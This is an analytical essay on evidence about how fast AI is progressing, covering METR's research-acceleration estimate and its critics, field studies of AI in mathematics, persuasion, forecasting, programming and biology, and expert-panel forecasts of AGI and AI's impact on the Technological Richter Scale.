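Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was wrong, and discuss several possible reasons without settling on one. They may well be right, since the original 4% was only as reliable as the model that produced it. But a model with an unknown fault is a doubtful source for a date three months away. Their predicted date also moves later when they require the simulated speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

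The evidence is a faster rise in one company's benchmark scores and METR's judgement about what caused it. The forecast that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 comes from models based on that judgement.

### One speed-up or a growing one?

Critics of the new forecasts mostly accept that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they doubt that AI caused the acceleration or that it will continue.

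The LessWrong user nostalgebraist made the most detailed case for another cause in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. The frontier of Epoch's public index began advancing roughly twice as fast in 2024, as developers introduced reasoning models, and nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why large-scale training in reasoning can't also explain Anthropic's.

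This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and its worry that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But it doesn't rule out METR's claim that AI accounts for most of the current pace. A new training method may have started the acceleration, with AI assistance now sustaining it as the method's easy gains run out. That account and nostalgebraist's would both produce roughly the same line on the public chart so far. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for its claim about the current pace are redacted, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible reading.

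Part of the rise may also be a single jump. Mythos Preview scored far above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the gain into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. At a doubling every four months, two months should have brought half a doubling. *dprkay's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. A jump alone does not fit, as METR had also found, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. At that pace, 24 months of progress at the earlier rate would take nearly 15 months, compared with fewer than 13 at METR's 1.9. The difference is two months, so the jump matters less for the forecasts than whether the rate will climb again.

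Ramez Naam argued in September that the pace of AI progress had not kept climbing. Epoch's index supports him for public models, because its pace has hardly changed since it sped up in 2024. The blogger thezvi agrees that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. However, they come from a handful of models that outsiders cannot test, and a few new points at the end of a short series can greatly change its slope.

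Even a real doubling caused by AI need not lead to further doublings. If each doubling in the quality of research methods takes twice as much work as the one before, what happens next depends on how much each doubling speeds up research. If each makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next takes a third longer, and progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If each makes research three times as fast, the next takes only two-thirds as long. Starting from 12 months, the doublings would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and so on. Any number of them would fit within three years, though in practice some limit would stop them first.

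In September 2026, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were still too weak to sustain themselves. METR's estimate is consistent with this because it measures how much faster research is going, whereas a self-sustaining loop depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra thinks this effect could be large, and that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR's evidence that some growth rates have risen further would support her, but readers can't see how large or lasting those rises were.

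Forecasters also differ on how much the report should change anyone's mind. thezvi changed his expectations only slightly, because the laboratories had been describing a similar acceleration for months and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in September. He thinks people who changed their forecasts a lot were probably right to, but had made a mistake earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Someone who already expected the pace to roughly double has less reason to change their dates. If their trend line includes the acceleration, adding METR's figure would count it twice.

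The next year of scores should help distinguish between these explanations. On the chart that dprkay redrew, METR's recent trend is about 29 index points a year. If a better training method gave Anthropic a one-time increase in pace, growth should stay near 29 points or fall as the gains run out. If AI assistance is driving the increase and the loop is strengthening, growth should rise well above 29 points, even without faster growth in computing power. Steady growth of 29 points would leave the cause unclear, because AI assistance might be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

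## From test scores to real work

Most index points and time horizons come from tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Few jobs consist only of such tasks, so researchers have also studied what AI does in actual work. The table shows how AI compared with people in six fields by late 2026.

| Field | Result | Compared with | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859 | All earlier attempts; a rival human proof is under review | The organisations behind the Lean proof checker and its library |
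| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours | Skilled programmers new to the project | METR |
| Persuasion | AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations | Champions and professional canvassers | Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford |
| Forecasting scientific advances | GPT-5.4 answered 49% of yes-or-no questions correctly | No people; always answering "no" scores 57% | University researchers |
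| Open-ended AI research | Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 produced two studies, both rejected | Researchers who had worked on the same questions | Those same researchers |
| Laboratory biology | Novices with language models did no better than novices without them | Novices with only the internet | The trial's investigators |

Only the programming and persuasion results compare AI directly with people on a shared measure. The biology trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it tested whether AI helps people rather than whether it outperforms them. A spellchecker makes writers faster even though it can't write, and a chess program can outplay people without helping those who ignore its advice.

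### What the mathematics results establish

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven unsolved math problems. Mathematicians had solved one by September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to another. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model produced a proof that the equations allow this.

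The proof uses an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the institute's wording of the problem allows. Three days later the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules require a proof to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before it considers a prize. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim one. The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

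On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper that makes a stronger claim: the same breakdown happens without any outside force. Nobody outside their team has been able to fully check the paper, because they did not release a file of numerical data that a key step needs.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The check covers only the statement written in the code, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

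Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But on 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its main library certified the statement and the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis to the library's version, and separate programs then checked the proof. This makes an error very unlikely, even though no human has read the whole argument. The Clay institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

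In October OpenAI had also published hundreds of results at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, so neither figure counts only verified theorems.

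It is less clear how far AI is ahead of mathematicians. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude then supplied steps he had not fully mastered. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had already shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which experts are still reading. If the proof holds up, AI had little or no lead there. People were also close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its proof. The October release is better evidence of a gap, because no mathematics department produces hundreds of results at once.

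Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because agents can try thousands of flawed arguments and the proof checker Lean will automatically reject them all. Understanding AI suggests that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Persuasion, forecasting and research

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report the results on debate champions and canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The donations are especially useful evidence because people gave real money instead of just telling a researcher they had changed their minds. However, persuading someone who is already listening is only part of a campaigner's job.

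AI does much worse at predicting science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether, how and when scientific advances would happen, using 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. In 79% of cases, GPT-5.4 picked the method that worked from four options, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

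GPT-5.4 also dated the advances 9.5 months too late on average, which Wu and colleagues count as a systematic error. Some of this error probably comes from how they built the test. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 thinks a discovery is equally likely in any month of the next two years. Her average guess is August 2026. But the test includes only discoveries made by March 2026, and under her forecast those come after about three and a half months on average. She will look more than eight months late even if her forecasts are reasonable. This effect doesn't explain the poor yes-or-no answers.

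In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since agents that succeed half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The papers' authors may also have judged work that differed from their own too harshly. But METR's November tests, in which models designed AI evaluations, had similar results.

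The biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to work with either the language models of that time or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the people with language models completed the whole series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, their chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out an enormous benefit from those models, but a useful one remains possible.

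### Programmers with and without AI

The best field evidence of AI's effect on work comes from programming, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. METR (2026) reports two experiments in which it randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

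| Study | AI tools | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| METR, follow-up, returning developers | Tools available from August 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| METR, follow-up, new developers | Tools available from August 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
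| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, up to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Proposed code changes per developer | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of tools, 2022 to 2026 | Software releases | 30% more |

#### Why METR's second experiment failed

METR's first trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they probably had less to gain from AI than newcomers. They also greatly overestimated how much it would speed them up, which is a reason to distrust the self-reports from Anthropic's staff.

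The follow-up had 57 developers, and METR considers its results unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

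For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Seven would each take her 10 hours by hand or 9 hours with AI, and the other three would each take 20 hours by hand or 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first seven, the experiment finds that AI saves 10% of her time. Across all ten, AI cuts her work from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. Because this kind of selection can hide time savings, METR thinks its new figures are probably a lower bound. It believes developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

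#### The company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied told its developers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. Proposed changes per active developer, whether or not they were accepted, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

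AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer's output rises by 60% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 45% (1.6/1.1 ≈ 1.45). Their main estimate is 46%. Two other standard methods gave only 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, because they treat much of the rise in early 2026 as something that would have happened without AI.

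They found little sign that developers had gamed the target. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, the typical change would have shrunk, but it grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But more code doesn't necessarily make software more useful, and He and colleagues did not measure how useful the code was. AI also seems to have helped much less in older projects, where the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in projects begun since 2022.

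Other developers had to review the extra code. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

He and his colleagues think their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

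#### More code than software

Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and found that the gain depended on which stage of the work they measured. With all three generations of tools, developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

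Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because a release needs both code and human work such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

output = ((*x*⁻³ + *y*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the amount of code and *y* is the human effort, both compared with their old levels. This is the same kind of formula that Hanson used to combine an old economy with a new one. If *x* and *y* both double, output doubles. If only the code doubles, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further.

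But if AI also doubles what each reviewer can handle, ten times the code raises output to 2.5 times its old level. A bottleneck can therefore hold back most of AI's effect for years, until the next stage speeds up. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI.

People don't necessarily use more software when more is available. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where a large benefit could most easily go unnoticed.

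### AI as normal technology

The gap between writing code and shipping software fits an argument that two Princeton computer scientists made before most of these studies appeared. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool whose effects will arrive through ordinary economic and social change, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

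*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case on the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan illustrates this with software in slides for the World Bank. Language models are the invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation, a product that people can use. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things to suit the technology, and everyone might have software made for their own needs.

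Each stage moves at its own speed. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor said he expected AI's impact to unfold gradually over decades.

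Narayanan and Kapoor's view conflicts more with the claim that AI will soon outpace people in most fields than with the claim that AI matters enormously. A technology as important as electricity would score at least 8 on Silver's scale and still be a normal technology by their definition.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation results are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion but don't refute it, since people who give to charity may be doing what they want. Wu and colleagues tested forecasts about science and had no human comparison group, so their results don't settle the prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

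Critics such as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reject the label. The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can do the innovation and diffusion itself. An AI agent can already write the software that connects a model to a company's records, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory around electric motors. If AI also speeds up AI research, as METR thinks it does at Anthropic, invention speeds up too.

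Erdil also objects to extrapolation in economic forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted a very small gain from AI by adding up the savings on tasks that models could already do. Erdil considers this method reasonable only for a technology that is just "LLMs, but better". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that new abilities will come and still reply that each one must pass through the same slow stages.

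### What the adoption figures show

If AI spreads slowly, most organisations should still be using it very little, and its effects on their results should be small. The best-known measure of AI use in the United States is a question the Census Bureau asks firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026) report its recent figures. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers earnings and AI agents, and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) covers OpenAI's sales.

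| Measure | Finding | Does it fit slow diffusion? |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | From 18% to 22% in eight months | Mostly |
| Companies reporting any effect on earnings | 37%, unchanged | Yes |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents | From 27% to 40% in a year | Only partly |
| Developers who say they use AI every day | Over 70% in 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | From over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026 | No |
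| Use of new apps in their first three months | No increase | Yes |

In the Census figure, a two-person bakery and a bank each count as one firm, and a firm that asks a chatbot for slogans counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. At half a percentage point a month, the share of US firms using AI would not pass 50% until 2031. That would be slow compared with the improvement in models but fast for a general-purpose technology, and adoption often speeds up before it levels off.

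OpenAI's revenue could double while few new firms adopt AI, because existing customers can spend much more. In He and colleagues' study of one company, Claude Code spending per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months. Axios put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources. Revenue is also money that customers spend, some of it on experiments that will fail. At $40 billion, OpenAI's revenue is about 0.03% of the $120 trillion that Alexander gives for the world economy, so the figures show that the AI business is growing quickly, not that AI has already transformed anything.

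The earnings figure is hard to interpret. If every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them all to lower prices. Customers then benefit, and no firm reports higher earnings. The flat 37% could also mean that AI isn't saving much money, or that firms are still paying for the reorganisation that will make it useful. Early electric factories went through a similar stage.

So far, the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account for most firms, but not for software. Developers took up AI within a few years, and one company changed how it reviews code in less than a year. Software may be a special case, because it spreads online, mistakes are often easy to reverse, and the people who build AI tools are programmers themselves. Or it may be an early case that other office work will follow. We can't tell which from the adoption figures.

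### Old models and moving bottlenecks

Nearly all the field studies cover models that their developers have since replaced. One of the main models in METR's study, which found that AI slowed developers down, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon about twelve times as long. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and the data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their strongest models of the year.

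A better model may change some of these results more than others. Better advice should help if novices failed in the laboratory because the advice was poor, but it may not help much if they failed because they handled the equipment badly. A model that writes better code will not produce many more releases if human reviewers remain the bottleneck, though one that reviewers can safely trust might. Few of the studies separate these causes, so forecasters can't simply adjust old results upwards in line with the latest benchmark scores.

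Good trials are also getting harder to run. The most reliable comparisons need people who are willing to do half their work without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are now the least willing. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, though it expects this last design to make refusals even more common. Studies of more recent tools mostly observe people who chose to use them, and the one careful randomised result for programmers is about models from early 2025.

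## What expert panels and surveys forecast

Estimating how likely AI is to outpace people in most fields, or to become the biggest technological change in history, requires weighing all the evidence together. Researchers have mostly done this by asking large groups of experts. Field studies measure what older models did at work, and trend lines extend benchmark scores, but neither gives these probabilities.

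### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP, the panel with the detailed definition of AGI, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twelve of them had been on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

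Each month the panellists get five or six questions, with background information and past data where available. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy.

For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100% to sound confident, her expected score worsens to 0.3. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, although Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top scorers can still tempt people to exaggerate.

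Of the roughly 4,000 experts the institute hoped to recruit, about 280 (7%) completed a survey. Others joined on the recommendation of invited experts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many take AI risk seriously, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. It can't help if, within every group, the people most excited about AI are also the most willing to answer surveys about it.

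### Predicting the panel's own answers

An accuracy prize needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. For most questions the institute plans to use published data, such as electricity statistics. Where no such data exist, it can ask the panel for its best estimate on the closing date. It used a version of this method for a question about the general pace of AI progress, and the results were easy to misread.

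The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

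An EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that these figures are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 15 = 29%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 29% of the panel to choose "rapid", gives the same answer. Readers therefore can't infer either panellist's own view from the 29%, and some panellists probably answered the simpler question about their own view by mistake.

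By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. A co-author of the paper defended the format in reply to the post, arguing that it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no other agreed answer.

The post also objected that the slow scenario isn't slow, since in it AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No option described a standstill, which may have led people to expect more progress. The author replied that "best match" also covers slower worlds, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool from which LEAP draws its superforecasters, made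 a related complaint about a later survey. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog summary and its full report give very different accounts. The company has a stake in the answer because the survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters.

The criticism about vote shares does not apply to LEAP's question about AGI, because the answers are real probabilities. However, they are probabilities that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If AGI arrives and the panel takes five years to reach that majority, the question counts the date of the majority.

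### Where the panel places AI on Silver's scale

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Answers used the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, farming is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The public expected less. In 2025, it put the chance of at least level 8 at 43%, compared with the experts' 63%.

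People who answered in both years raised their forecasts.

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Since each level means ten times the impact, a rise of 0.2 increases the forecast impact by about 60%, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 multiplies it by nearly two and a half. The two groups' forecasts are now much closer. Even so, the typical forecast changed only modestly over nine months of fast progress in AI. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

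The scale is logarithmic, so averaging the levels, which puts AI on par with electricity, gives a lower result than averaging the impacts. If a 7 counts as 1, an 8 as 10, a 9 as 100 and a 10 as 1,000, the experts' probabilities give a mean impact of about 138, which is level 9.1. The 11% chance of a 10 accounts for four-fifths of that mean. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic and geometric means differed for the same reason.

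To be the biggest technological change so far, AI would have to surpass fire, farming and the printing press, which Silver rates as 9s. A 10 would put it above them, while a 9 would only put it in the same group. If AI were a 9 and as likely as each of a dozen earlier 9s to be the largest, it would have a 1 in 13 chance of ranking first. That adds about 2 percentage points to the 11% chance of a 10. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 13% chance, and at most 35%, that AI will be the biggest technological change in history by 2040, though it could become the biggest later.

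Silver's scale counts harm as well as benefit, but a mass catastrophe probably accounts for only part of the panel's 11% probability for level 10. In the next survey, the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The comparison is loose because the 11% is an average, which a few high estimates can raise, while the 5% and 1% are medians.

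### Silver's frequency rule as a base rate

Inventions at each level of Silver's scale are about a tenth as common as those one level below. Under this rule, of 1,000 inventions that reach at least level 7, 900 should stop at level 7, 90 at level 8 and nine at level 9, and one should reach level 10. The table compares these shares with the experts' forecasts. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from the rule's share to the forecast, measured as the probability of seeing that evidence if AI reaches the level divided by the probability of seeing it if AI doesn't.

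| AI reaches at least | Silver's rule | Experts | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 10% | 70% | 21 times |
| Level 9 | 1% | 35% | 53 times |
| Level 10 | 0.1% | 11% | About 120 times |

For level 9, the rule gives odds of 1 to 99, while the experts give odds of 35 to 65. Moving from the rule's odds to the experts' takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 53. Reaching the superforecasters' 31.5% takes a factor of about 46. These factors assume that AI is certain to reach level 7. The experts aren't quite certain of that, so the true factors are slightly larger.

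The gap for level 9 is easier to judge in two steps. The evidence for the first step, from level 7 to level 8, is fairly good. Language models already do some work in most office jobs, whereas credit cards and social media each do one kind of thing. AI also probably meets the economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology. Few inventions that stop at level 7 have had these traits.

The second step, from level 8 to level 9, is harder to justify. Under the rule, one in ten inventions that reach level 8 would be expected to go on to level 9, but the experts' figures imply one in two. Justifying those figures takes evidence that is nine times as likely if AI reaches level 9 as if it stops at level 8. Today's benchmark scores and sales probably fall well short of that, because we could easily see them even if AI turned out to matter about as much as electricity. If we were certain to see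 them when AI reaches level 9, and had a 50% chance of seeing them when it stops at level 8, they would raise the chance of level 9 only from 10% to 18%.

Better evidence would be about effects that electricity and computers did not have. One such effect would be AI taking over most research work, so that inventions in every field arrive faster. Another would be AI replacing people in most occupations, which is Garfinkel's condition for a revolutionary technology. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is relevant to the first effect, but METR published it six months after the survey.

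The experts' figures require even stronger evidence because the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040, while Silver's rule covers the level an invention eventually reaches. Steam, for example, had its greatest effect on British growth about a century after Watt's engine. If only half of the inventions that reach level 9 did so as fast as AI would have to, the base rate falls to 0.5%. The evidence would then have to be more than 100 times as likely if AI will reach level 9 by 2040 as if it won't.

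But the rule is a weak base rate. Nobody has counted how many inventions belong at each level, and the rule's best support is that it predicts about the right number of 9s. His own examples suggest a different ratio. Of the five from the last 600 years that he places at level 8 or 9, two are 9s (the printing press and nuclear weapons) and three are 8s. That ratio is close to the experts' one in two, but it is weak support for their forecast because he chose the examples to illustrate the scale, and people remember 9s better than 8s.

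Alexander counts by progress instead of years, but this doesn't fix the problem with the experts' numbers. In a modern lifetime, it makes big inventions at every level more frequent by the same factor, so the ratio between levels doesn't change.

The larger problem is the comparison class. "Inventions that reach level 7" groups AI with credit cards, and a narrower class gives a higher rate. Freitas-Groff's estimates for how often a major invention transforms society ran from 1.25% to 17.8%. To reach the experts' 35%, someone who starts from 17.8% needs evidence that is about 2.5 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, and someone who starts from 1.25% needs a ratio of about 43. The rule's 1% is therefore probably too low a starting point for AI. It is still a useful check, because it shows that a one in three chance of AI matching the Industrial Revolution within 15 years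 is a bold forecast, even if it sounds moderate next to the claims of AI companies.

### Dates for AGI

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80% probability gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so agreement becomes more likely than not around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people. The 20% chance by 2039 is the relevant figure for the claim that AI will outpace humans in most fields within a few years, and the chance by 2030 must be lower.

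That 20% is lower than the 35% chance the experts give AI of reaching at least level 9 by 2040. Some experts presumably think AI could matter as much as farming without beating nine in ten professionals at almost everything, or before the panel agrees that it does. Part of the difference may also arise because the institute reports averages for one question and medians for the other.

A third forecast from the survey is easier to compare with data. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model in METR's data could complete 1.5-hour tasks with that reliability, so reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. Even at METR's slow, long-run rate of seven months per doubling, that happens in September 2027. The experts were therefore predicting a marked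 slowdown, or had not worked out where the trend led. In the second case, their dates for AGI may also be too late, although AGI by LEAP's definition requires far more than programming.

#### How much the wording matters

In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The researchers gave 2047 for the first, called high-level machine intelligence, and 2116 for the second, called full automation of labour. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers answered from a general impression, picturing nurses and judges when they read "occupation" and something on a screen when they read "task".

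The author who defended LEAP's questions thinks it is debatable whether automating every task is the same as automating every occupation. Workers may do things that no list of their job's tasks includes. If so, the lists are incomplete, and a forecast about "every task" covers less than it seems to.

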